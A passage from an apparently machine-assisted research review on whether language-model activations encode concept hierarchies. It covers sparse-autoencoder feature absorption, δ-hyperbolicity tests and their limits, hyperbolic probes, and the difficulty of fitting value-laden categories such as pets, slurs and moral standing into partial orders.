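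They also studied 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using a hierarchy that is exact by definition because every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each group of words, they took the most selective feature that fires on at least 70 percent of its words. Of 58,104 nested pairs of groups, only 0.8 percent had nested features. In 39 percent, both groups had the same feature, and in 29 percent neither feature contained the other. The features seem to mean something like "this letter is near the start", so "tw" can end up under "w" instead of "t". Intersecting all the features that cover a letter, as FCA does, was no better. The intersection missed many of the letter's words in 84 percent of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99 percent for the others.

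Spelling is an odd kind of hierarchy, and the results on meaning are more mixed. Weekdays have their own features, but 60 percent of the weekday pairs fall outside the feature for "time". Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found each feature's parent, the smallest other feature that contains it. When the parent fired on less than 1 percent of tokens, 70 percent of the pairs were genuine is-a pairs, such as CNN under news media. But for 87 percent of the features, the parent fired on at least 1 percent of tokens.

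### Feature absorption

SAEs also tend to hide containments that exist. Suppose the activation for "dog" is m + δ, where m is the mammal direction and δ is what distinguishes dogs. A dictionary containing m and δ needs two features to reconstruct it, while a dictionary containing m and m + δ needs only the second. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training favours the one that uses fewer features. The mammal feature then doesn't fire on dogs, which is called feature absorption. Cao and colleagues give the example of a feature for female names that covers all of them except "Lily", because that name has its own feature.

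Absorption could badly mislead an auditor. If a feature for "person" did not activate on the word "prisoner", the model would seem not to class prisoners as people, even though the sparsity penalty might have caused the missing activation.

How often this happens depends on how many features may fire at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured it in Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features. In their data, the parent is a feature for a letter, and a child is a feature for some of the words that begin with it:

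| Features firing per token | Parent fires when a child fires | Tokens where only a child fires | Letters half covered by one parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 8.9 |

Containment looks almost perfect in the last row only because the parent has become so broad that it fires on at least half the words for each of about nine letters. Anyone claiming that one feature contains another should therefore report the SAE's sparsity.

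A feature's half-space may capture more of the hierarchy than the set of tokens on which it fires. In the sparsest Top-K SAEs, the parent's score was above zero on 85 to 96 percent of the tokens where only a child fired, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random feature. Most of these tokens were therefore in the parent's half-space, but the parent did not fire because other features had higher scores. A readout that uses scores before the ranking step could recover some of these containments. The encoder directions w alone could not be used to recover them, because those of parent and child were nearly perpendicular.

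It is unclear whether larger dictionaries would solve the problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts three stages: small SAEs learn one feature for a family of concepts, medium ones learn combined parent-child features and lose the parent, and sufficiently large ones recover the parent and each child separately. Absorption was still increasing with size in the SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested, so those SAEs may be in the middle stage.

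Zhang, Yuan and colleagues use "absorption" for something different, the replacement of several child features by a single family feature. Let each child be v + αr, where v is the shared direction, r is the child's own direction and α is its strength. If k children are present at once and each active feature costs λ, representing them separately costs kλ. Using only v costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, which is cheaper when

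$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This is plausible for a text about many animals, but a single word rarely refers to a dog, a wolf and a goldfish at once. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the similarity of features to parents versus children followed the predicted order across WordNet families, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. None of 500 sets of randomly assigned siblings matched this result. But adding a child's direction to the activations made words for the parent category more likely by the same median amount as adding the parent's direction, so the results identify families but don't show which member is the parent.

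### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

Another approach is to train an SAE with a built-in hierarchy. In the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, every feature below the top level has one parent and is set to zero whenever that parent is inactive. This guarantees containment, so the containment is not evidence about the language model. To exclude meaningless pairs, they also train a classifier to recognise the inputs on which the child is active, and require both features' directions to align with the classifier's. Their definition of a parent therefore combines containment with similarity of direction.

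A tree cannot place dog under both mammal and pet. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai et al., 2026) introduced AG-SAE, which allows a feature to have zero, one or several parents. It evaluates each set of parents as a whole. On most inputs where the child fires, all the parents must fire too. Together they must approximate the child's contribution, and the child must add something that they lack. The graph then guides further training of the features, and the procedure repeats until the graph and the features are stable.

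In an artificial dataset with 24 known features, AG-SAE recovered every set of parents, including all eight pairs. Tree SAE and a similar method, HSAE, found two of the eight single parents and none of the pairs. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, AG-SAE left about 65 percent of features without links. Of the features with parents, 23.6 percent had more than one. Fewer than 3 percent of nouns in WordNet have more than one parent, although features and nouns are not the same kind of thing.

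One example is close to a true meet. A feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which fire on appeal courts, on forms of the word "appeal" and on the parties to a case. The child fires on 484 tokens, all three parents fire together on 448, and 442 tokens are in both sets, so the child's firing set is close to the intersection of its parents' firing sets.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on held-out text. A language model judged whether each link made sense, and two further tests checked whether the link predicted activations and whether the child added information. The table gives percentages:

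| Method | Absorption | Link makes sense, one parent | Link makes sense, several parents | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, graph added later | 51.4 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 40.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added later | 12.7 | 30.4 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 56.9 | n/a | 51.1 |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23.3 | n/a | 18.8 |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 69.6 |

A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from smaller parts of its dictionary, which encourages general features. Reducing absorption evidently doesn't make a hierarchy meaningful. Tree SAE has the least absorption but the fewest sensible links, while the ordinary SAE has the most absorption but ranks second for sensible single-parent links.

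The comparison favours AG-SAE to some extent, because its training rewards properties similar to those that two of the three tests measure. Similarly, Tree SAE beat its competitors on a test that Cao and colleagues built from their own two conditions. The judgments of meaning are more independent of AG-SAE's training, and on these it leads the ordinary SAE by about 8 points for single parents and 17 for multiple parents.

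### Hierarchies that follow the training method

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) lists the properties a concept hierarchy should have. Children should be more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. A parent should activate whenever a child does, usually at least as strongly, and its activation should rise with the child's. The paper tests six kinds of SAE on image representations, using 500,000 images to build each graph and another 500,000 to evaluate it.

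Most of the hierarchies were shallow. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the graph from an ordinary Top-K SAE had about 2,120 features, of which only 80 were at the third level or deeper. One type of Matryoshka SAE had 1,147 of its 3,341 features at those levels. An SAE with a fixed two-level hierarchy fired consistently, but its child features were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

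The ordinary SAE grouped features sensibly, but even when parent and child both fired, a stronger child activation tended to go with a weaker parent activation. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and a yes-or-no measure of coverage misses it. Some of the groupings also are not based on is-a relations. In one graph, angels fall under birds, probably because of their wings, and billiards falls under the same parent as swimming pools, because English uses "pool" for both.

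The pattern was much the same for CLIP, for a model trained on images alone and for the image representations inside Gemma-4. Grandien and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the difficulties come from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the underlying vectors. If this also holds for text, a missing link between two features may come from the SAE rather than the language model.

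## Testing whether activations are hyperbolic

We can use half-spaces and sparse features to test containment. We can also test distance alone, by checking whether the distances between a model's activations match those in a tree. This requires only a table of distances, with no labels or fitted map. If they did match, hyperbolic space would be a natural choice for a readout.

### The four-point test

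Four points a, b, c and d split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances:

$$d(a,b)+d(c,d), \qquad d(a,c)+d(b,d), \qquad d(a,d)+d(b,c)$$

Call the largest sum L, the middle one M and the smallest S. The δ-hyperbolicity of the four points is

$$\delta = \frac{L - M}{2}$$

and the δ of a larger set is the highest value among all its groups of four.

In a tree, δ is always zero. Suppose dog and wolf sit under mammal, and goldfish and trout sit under fish. The two mammals are two links apart, as are the two fish, and each mammal is four links from each fish. The three sums are 8, 8 and 4. The two larger sums are equal because both count the path between mammal and fish twice.

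The corners of a square with sides of length 1 have a δ of 0.41, because opposite corners are √2 apart and the sums are 2.83, 2 and 2. Doubling the sides would double δ, so researchers divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set, which gives 0.29 for any square. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2019) uses twice this ratio, 2δ/diameter, which is 0.59 for a square, and several later papers do the same.

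### The largest possible values

The ratio δ/diameter can't exceed 1/2, whatever the distances. To see why, let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, with p = d(a,b) and p ≥ q. Going from a to b by way of c is at least as long as going directly, and so is going by way of d. Adding the two detours gives

$$2p \ \le\ d(a,c)+d(c,b)+d(a,d)+d(d,b) \ =\ M + S \ \le\ 2M$$

So M is at least p, and L − M is at most q, which is at most the diameter. Four towns evenly spaced on a ring road reach this limit. Neighbouring towns are 1 apart and opposite towns are 2 apart, so the sums are 4, 2 and 2, and L − M is 2, the same as the diameter.

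Straight-line distances have a lower limit, because they also obey Ptolemy's inequality:

$$pq \ \le\ d(a,c)\,d(b,d) + d(a,d)\,d(b,c)$$

Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the right-hand side is at most M²/4 + S²/4, which is at most M²/2. Therefore M ≥ √(2pq), and

$$L - M \ \le\ p + q - \sqrt{2pq}$$

If q is at most half of p, the previous argument already gives L − M ≤ q ≤ p/2. If q is larger than that, the bound above grows with q and peaks at q = p, where it equals (2 − √2)p. In both cases

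$$\frac{\delta}{\text{diameter}} \ \le\ \frac{2-\sqrt2}{2} \approx 0.293$$

The square reaches this limit, so no four points in flat space of any dimension are less tree-like than a square. On the doubled scale, the limits are 1 for distances in general and 0.59 for straight-line distances.

These limits affect how to interpret some published values. Khrulkov and colleagues measured doubled ratios of 0.17 to 0.26 for the features that image-recognition networks compute, and called the images quite hyperbolic because the values are much closer to 0 than to 1. But they measured these features with straight-line distances, for which the doubled ratio can't exceed 0.59. The 0.97 they gave for a sphere as a comparison is possible only with distances along its surface.

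### Why random points look like a tree

If all the points in a set are equally far apart, the three sums are always equal and δ is zero. These distances fit a star, a tree in which every point hangs directly from one centre. A star has no intermediate categories, so it doesn't show which concepts belong together.

Random points in high dimension are nearly all the same distance apart. If each of n coordinates follows a standard normal distribution, the distance between two points is typically about √(2n), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large n is. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all distances lie between 87 and 94. In *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, Gilbert and Yim (2024) show that the average δ of suitably rescaled Gaussian points falls to zero as the dimension grows. They warn that someone who finds a small δ might wrongly conclude that the data came from a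 hyperbolic space.

Their paper also shows that the four-point test misses a difference between trees and flat space, because it uses only the distances between the given points. In a tree, each side of a triangle runs along the other two, but in flat space the triangle between three random points stays wide open in any number of dimensions.

Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025), in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, call the effect "emergent hyperbolicity". They point out that earlier studies compared embeddings with hundreds of dimensions with a two-dimensional disk and an ordinary sphere. They instead compared their DNA embeddings with Gaussian points of the same dimension, and found that δ was significantly lower for the embeddings in 25 of 43 datasets. Even so, δ was only weakly correlated with how much hyperbolic networks improved on flat ones (−0.35 for one design and −0.21 for another).

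The formula ignores the sum S, which is more informative. For the four animals, (M − S)/2 is 2, the number of links between mammal and fish, while in a star it is zero. For random points in high dimension, the gap between M and S is on average as large as the gap between L and M, so comparing the two gaps would separate a deep tree from noise. Dividing by the diameter doesn't separate them, because the diameter grows with the dimension while both gaps stay about the same size.

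The test can even give noise a better score than a real taxonomy. If refinements are perpendicular, as in the geometry of Park and colleagues, squared distances are tree distances, but plain distances are not. For the chain animal, mammal, dog, terrier with refinements of equal length, plain distances give a ratio of 0.03, while equidistant points with no hierarchy give 0, the best possible score.

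### Low δ in token embeddings

Yang, B B and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that language models are hyperbolic, in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. They studied token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent a model's input before the first layer. They used straight-line distances to compute the doubled ratio for the tokens of each prompt in four sets of arithmetic problems. The averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B, with two older LLaMA models in between. They interpreted these values as a sign of strong tree-like structure, comparing them with 0 for a tree and 0.99 for a sphere.

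Random points give similar values. By a rough calculation, 60 independent Gaussian points have a doubled ratio of between 0.05 and 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-7B's embeddings, and about 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so they behave like random points in a space with fewer dimensions. Without a comparison with random points that vary in the same way, the measured values are therefore not evidence of a tree.

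Yang and colleagues also found that the lengths of the embeddings follow a pattern:

| Example words | Mean count in the problems | Mean length, LLaMA3-8B | Mean length, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| to, in, is | 4,937 | 0.353 | 1.027 |
| how, much, cost | 2,710 | 0.456 | 1.429 |
| animal, fruit, size | 293 | 0.499 | 1.494 |
| dog, apple, purple | 97 | 0.569 | 1.501 |

(The counts are for LLaMA3-8B. For LLaMA-13B, the last one is 139 and the others are nearly the same.)

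The paper interprets this as a hierarchy with general terms near the origin and specific ones farther out, as in a Poincaré embedding. Word frequency explains the table equally well, and the first row better, since "to" and "is" are common but are not general terms for anything. The step from "animal" to "dog", which matters most for a taxonomy, is the smallest in LLaMA-13B, at half a percent. Pairs in which the general word is rarer would distinguish the two explanations. "Mammal" is much rarer than "dog" in ordinary text, so its vector should be longer than the vector for "dog" if length follows frequency, and shorter if length follows generality. The paper acknowledges that the link between frequency and length is only a correlation.

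Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, tested the influence of frequency directly. He drew 2,000 words from each of two older published sets of 300-dimensional word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, and compared them with Gaussian points that had the same mean and covariance. With all vectors scaled to length one, as is usual for cosine similarity, δ/diameter was 0.095 for GloVe and 0.107 for its Gaussian points, and 0.086 for word2vec and 0.100 for its Gaussian points. Both differences are within two standard deviations of what random draws produce.

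Without this scaling, GloVe looked much more like a tree, with a δ of 0.047 against 0.097. To find out why, Quigley trained new vectors on part of Wikipedia and on copies with the words shuffled within blocks of 100 million. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts, so "dog" no longer appears near "wolf" more often than chance predicts. The vectors from the shuffled text had a δ below that of their Gaussian points by 22 percent with word2vec and 10 percent with GloVe, which were larger gaps than for the real text. Frequency and vector length are therefore enough to produce a low δ.

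The real word vectors contain structure that the random points lack, but δ doesn't detect it. Each word's immediate neighbourhood has far fewer dimensions than the neighbourhood of a Gaussian point, and in the Wikipedia vectors most of this difference disappears when the text is shuffled. Quigley also looked for a hierarchy above the level of words by computing δ for the centres of several hundred word clusters, and again found nothing beyond what random points would show. δ was slightly below the random average in every test on individual words, so a small effect remains possible. Nobody has yet published the same test for the activations of a large language model.

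Yang and colleagues then built HypLoRA, which fine-tunes a model through an added component in hyperbolic space. On arithmetic problems, Gemma-7B scored 71.2 percent with HypLoRA and 68.6 percent with LoRA, the standard method it modifies. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.3 percent with HypLoRA and 80.8 percent with LoRA. LoRA adds only a linear map, whereas HypLoRA's component is nonlinear and responds to the length of each vector. Patil and colleagues cite the gains as validating hyperbolic geometry, but they could come from the nonlinearity alone. Comparing HypLoRA with a flat component that has a similar nonlinearity would test this.

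### Impossible values in an atlas of activations

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to every layer of ten models. For each of 2,748 prompts and each layer, they sampled 2,000 groups of four tokens, which gave 818,904 measurements. They conclude that middle layers are far from tree-like, final layers are closer to a tree, and training on code makes the hidden states for code prompts more tree-like.

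The formula in the paper is δ/diameter, without doubling, and the distances are straight lines. No value can therefore exceed 0.293. These are the medians for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Code | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Commonsense | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Truthfulness | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

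Every median is above the limit. Even where the median is lowest, at 0.310, three quarters of the prompts score 0.296 or more. The final layers of the other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have medians between 0.405 and 0.694, which are also impossible. If the software had doubled the ratio, the limit would be 0.59, still far below the 0.995 found in the middle layers.

The software must have computed something other than the formula in the paper. Because we don't know what it computed, we can't correct the values by rescaling them, or treat a difference between two layers or two models as evidence about tree structure. We also can't work out what the values measure from the paper's control with a randomly initialised network.

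Even correct values would not describe a taxonomy, because the points in this atlas, and in the study of token embeddings, are the tokens of one prompt. Their distances could form a tree because of grammar, word order or repetition, even if the model doesn't represent dog as a kind of mammal. Testing for a taxonomy requires one vector per concept, averaged over contexts.

### Hyperbolic probes

A probe can find structure that occupies only a small part of the activation, which a test on all the distances would miss. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) looked for dependency trees, which represent grammar, in BERT, an early language model. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it modifies or completes, so in "a wild day" both "a" and "wild" are linked to "day". The probe uses a matrix to map each activation to 64 numbers and then places the result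 in the Poincaré ball. A second matrix, applied inside the ball, mainly improves numerical stability. Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared hyperbolic distance between two words match the number of links between them in the tree.

The score is the percentage of links that the probe recovers:

| Vectors | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
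| Vectors that encode only word order | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The first two rows are controls whose vectors contain little grammar. The hyperbolic probe doesn't recover better trees from them than the Euclidean probe does, so its advantage on BERT depends on information in the activations. That advantage was largest for probes with few dimensions, and it shrank to nothing as Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature to zero.

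But both probes apply a linear map to the same flat activations and differ in the formula they then use to compute distances. The controls show that the activations contain grammatical information, but they can't show that BERT stores it in a curved form, because one formula may suit the same information better.

A recent study makes a stronger claim about reasoning. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a paper for an ICLR 2026 workshop, compares two models built on Qwen2.5: a standard one, and a version that learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The author's own account, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, gives the details. The models worked on 1,000 problems from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, with one to five steps each. Probes with five dimensions predicted how many steps apart two points in the argument were. The scores below are rank correlations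 with the true distances, from fivefold cross-validation, at layer 27:

| Model | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 |

In the reasoning model, the flat probe scored about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21 and deteriorated only after that.

The steps of each puzzle form a single chain, which fits exactly on a straight line in flat or hyperbolic space. The author concludes that the advantage must come from the model's internal geometry. But a chain has no branches, so it doesn't need the extra room that hyperbolic space provides, and the cause may be something else that differs between the probes. Vector length could play a part, because a few unusually long vectors can distort a flat fit. Between layers 25 and 27 of the reasoning model, the average length of the activations fell by 41 percent while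 the variance of their lengths tripled. The setup also rescales the largest distances to keep the calculation stable. If only the hyperbolic probe had this step, it may explain part of the advantage. Scaling all activations to the same length before fitting either probe would be a simple check.

The choice of tokens mattered as much as the geometry. At layer 27 of the reasoning model, a hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on activations at words such as "wait" and "therefore", but 0.390 on the average over all tokens. At earlier layers, the average did better.

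### Fewer coordinates or a curved model

If a hyperbolic probe wins with five dimensions, that means five curved coordinates capture the distances better than five flat ones. This is true of any large tree, and the advantage may not hold with more coordinates. In Bansal and Benton's test on WordNet, it was gone at 50 dimensions, and the activations in the reasoning study have 3,584.

Evidence of curvature in the model itself would have to come from how the model uses its activations. For example, we could test whether edits along hyperbolic paths change its output more reliably than edits of the same size along straight lines. Without a result like that, a small hyperbolic readout may still be useful as a compact map of the concepts, but it doesn't show that the activations are hyperbolic.

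### Choosing the origin, scale and curvature

To place activations in hyperbolic space, a researcher has to choose which vector goes at the centre, how far from the centre to put a vector of a given length, and how strongly the space curves.

Scale alone can make data look like a tree. As shown earlier, the direct distance between two points at right angles in the Poincaré ball rises from 76 percent of the path through the centre at radius 0.5 to 95 percent at radius 0.999, close to the 100 percent of a tree. Multiplying all vectors by about seven moves two such points that far outward but changes only the units of the activations. Increasing the curvature has the same effect, so scale and curvature are a single choice.

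Khrulkov and colleagues suggest deriving the curvature from the data, with the formula

$$c = \left(\frac{0.144}{2\delta/\text{diameter}}\right)^2$$

where the space has curvature −c, and 0.144 is the doubled ratio for a Poincaré ball cut off just short of its rim. The formula gave about 0.33 for their images, although 0.05 sometimes worked better. It also inherits the problem with high dimension. The random Gaussian points above, with a doubled ratio of about 0.05, would call for a curvature of about −8, far stronger than for the images. HypLoRA instead learns the curvature during training, but the result depends on the starting value. Two different starting values gave Gemma3-4B average accuracies of 75.8 and 77.8 percent, and the best value varied with the model and the task.

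The choice of origin is also arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but changes hyperbolic ones, because it changes how far each point is from the origin. For unembedding vectors, this shift doesn't affect the model's predictions either, since it changes every token's score by the same amount. Subtracting the average vector first can therefore change whether "animal" lies nearer the origin than "dog".

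Khrulkov and colleagues note that all points of the ball are equivalent in hyperbolic geometry, and that the centre becomes special in their networks only because the other layers are Euclidean. The images near the centre in those networks are ambiguous, whereas the people near the centre in the Poincaré embedding of the Enron emails were executives. A concept near the centre of a readout is therefore general only if the fitting procedure places general concepts there.

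## Why value-laden categories are hard to fit into a partial order

The hierarchies tested so far mostly concern animals, places and other things whose classification rarely hurts anyone. An audit of a model's values would look at categories such as person, pet, livestock, pest, terrorist, harm and consent. These are value-laden, meaning that placing something in one of them changes how people should treat it. Calling a rat a mammal describes its biology, but calling it a pest suggests that we may kill it. A rule can also make a neutral category value-laden. If a law banned painful experiments on mammals only, classifying an animal as a mammal would give it legal protection from them.

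Most value-laden categories are roles, acts or verdicts, and inclusion scores in the lattice study were lower for events and cognition than for animals. A more basic difficulty is that cones and boxes are designed for a partial order with definite members, and people's categories often don't form one.

### Sled dogs and pets

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for chains in which people accept both links but reject the conclusion. Twenty students judged whether 80 objects belonged to kinds such as chair and lamp, and whether the same objects were furniture. Among the cases where a student counted the kind as furniture, 22 percent broke transitivity. For example, half of the students agreed that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight broad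 categories, the figure was 21 percent.

One chain in the second experiment ran through the category pet. All 22 students accepted that dogs are pets, and they judged some particular animals as follows:

| Animal | A dog but not a pet | A dog and a pet | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| jackal | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| husky in a sled team | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| wolf | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Alsatian guard dog | 7 | 15 | 0 |

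At the end, the students rated the general statements again, and the exceptions they had just named did not make them any less confident.

The percentages don't show how common such chains are, because Hampton picked objects that he expected to break transitivity about a quarter of the time. Some of the chains may depend on a word with two meanings, such as "lamp" for a car headlight. In that case, students who kept to one meaning would have denied that a headlight is a lamp. Hampton checked 44 objects for such denials and concluded that double meanings could explain at most half of them.

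His explanation is that people take "dogs are pets" to mean that dogs are typically pets. Dogs resemble pets because they live in homes and have names, but a sled husky resembles other dogs because of its body and behaviour, so it need not resemble a pet. The students were therefore not contradicting themselves, but they weren't describing inclusion.

Nearly everyone accepts that dogs are pets, yet not every sled dog is a pet. Boxes can represent this if inclusion only requires most of one box to lie inside the other, since that rule isn't transitive. Exact containment is transitive, so a readout that requires it must either count every sled dog as a pet or reject "dogs are pets", a kind of statement that is very common in the text language models are trained on.

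### Slurs and borderline cases

A partial order also merges any two concepts that have exactly the same members. A slur and the neutral name for a group apply to the same people, so cones and boxes would give both words the same region, even though the slur also expresses contempt. That difference matters most to an auditor, who would have to detect it with some other measurement, such as the distance from each word to words of contempt.

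Regions also need boundaries, and people don't draw them consistently. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two sessions to judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, by whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. On borderline cases such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers.

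Value-laden categories have borderline cases too, such as consent under pressure from an employer, or a hen that has a name and also supplies eggs. But the decisions that depend on them are often all or nothing. A court, for example, must either accept the consent or reject it. A half-space also gives a yes or no answer, but the person who fits it sets the threshold. Boxes avoid a hard threshold by giving a probability, but this is easy to misread. If P(pet | hen) is 0.5, it could mean that half of all hens are pets or that every hen is partly a pet. The geometry is the same in both cases, although they call for different treatment of any particular hen.

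### One pig, three categories

A pig can be a pet, livestock or a laboratory animal, depending on who keeps it and why. We can keep the order intact by adding concepts such as "pet pig", which falls under both pig and pet. But the plain concept pig then falls under neither pet nor livestock, so we can't tell from the order how to treat a pig until we specify its role.

This matters for activations because researchers usually average them over contexts. Suppose a readout scores "pig" on a line from livestock (negative) to pet (positive), and the word scores 2 in stories about pets and −1 in farming reports. The average over equal numbers of both is 0.5, so the pig counts as a pet. If four out of five texts are farming reports, the average is −0.4 and the pig counts as livestock. The classification depends on the mix of texts, even though the model processes each text the same way.

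What models write about animals also depends on how people use the animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared 17 models and found that they judged using animals for meat to be wrong 28 percent of the time and using them for fur to be wrong 49 percent of the time. These figures measure stated judgments and don't show how activations represent the animals.

### Disputed inclusions

People may also agree on every fact about an animal and still disagree about its category. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes several rival grounds for moral standing. Peter Singer bases it on sentience, the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan bases it on being the "subject of a life", with beliefs, desires, memory and an identity over time. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh look instead at a being's relationship to us. *Artificial Persons* (2026) treats what it calls the moral powers as a ground separate from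 sentience. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) recounts that even among those who accept sentience as the test, the list of animals that might pass has grown from mammals to other vertebrates, and then to arthropods and to octopuses and their relatives.

Each of these positions could be a perfectly good partial order. Combining them is harder, because a majority can break transitivity even when every individual respects it:

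| | Octopuses are sentient | All sentient beings have moral standing | Octopuses have moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If we keep only the links that everyone accepts, we always get a partial order, but in this example no links remain. Language models learn from the writing of many people who disagree in this way. A broken chain in a model's vectors may therefore come from a mixture of views that are each consistent, and a readout that forces the vectors into one order would hide the disagreement.

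### The person categories in WordNet

A readout's score also depends on the values in the hierarchy it is scored against. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, takes its categories from WordNet, including 2,832 for people. Its creators had removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a word such as "derogatory" or "slur", but some offensive ones remained. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked twelve graduate students from four countries to review the remaining categories. The students marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, or if applying it to someone could cause offence, as with religion or sexual orientation.

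The researchers judged 1,593 of the categories, or 56 percent, unsafe. These categories accounted for 600,040 images, slightly more than half of all the images of people. The researchers provisionally accepted the other 1,239 categories but found that people can recognise only 158 of them in a picture. A photograph doesn't show, for example, whether someone is a philanthropist.

The students judged whether a label belongs in an image collection, not whether its is-a link is true. Twelve students in one department are also a narrow panel, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time. Still, their audit reveals a problem with scoring readouts against WordNet. A readout gains points for placing a slur under person as if it were simply another kind of person. It also loses points for placing person under animal, because WordNet's designers put the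 two side by side.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that classifications embody political and moral choices that become hard to see once everyone uses them. One of their examples is apartheid South Africa, where a person's official race determined where they could live and whom they could marry.

### Moral foundations in activations

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for moral categories inside language models by measuring how well a category can be separated from other text, or how similar two categories are. None includes among its main results a test of whether one category's region lies inside another's.

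Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a theory from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, he trained a linear probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences on the same topic with similar wording. The main model was OLMo-2 1B. All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy at their best layer, though on small test sets. He then compared the probes' directions at layer 7 with two controls:

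| Directions compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| six moral foundations | 0.26 |
| six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 |
| six non-moral concepts that share one set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The moral directions therefore have something in common that the matched controls lack. We would expect this if the foundations were siblings under a general concept of morality, since siblings such as mammal and bird also shared a component in the work of Park and colleagues. But moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he didn't run a control for emotion. The last row shows that a shared set of neutral texts can make unrelated concepts look alike, which could also affect other studies.

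The theory also predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The directions did not form these groups at any layer, but the test could not have reached the usual level of significance because there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered activations from the 7B model without using the labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations, with an agreement of 0.032 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes can therefore separate categories even when the activations barely cluster by those categories.

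Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They estimated directions for five foundations from short scenarios, using breaches of social convention as a control, and tested them on human-labelled Reddit posts. At the best layer of each base model, moral and comparison posts differed in score by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the lower end, the two sets overlap almost completely. Adding the directions to activations shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion in 68 of 70 cases, which is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour.

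Further training can change this geometry considerably. After instruction tuning, the separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five foundations became less separable in Qwen2.5-7B. An audit of a base model may therefore not apply to the version people use.

### A circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values on a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, estimated vectors for 20 values in Qwen3.5-9B and compared their similarities with this circle. They also tested a hierarchy, in which two values are at distance 1 in the same family, 2 in the same larger group, 5 if unrelated and 10 if their groups are opposed. The scores are rank correlations:

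| Vectors | Circle | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Base model, best steering method | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned model, raw activations | 0.13 | 0.15 |
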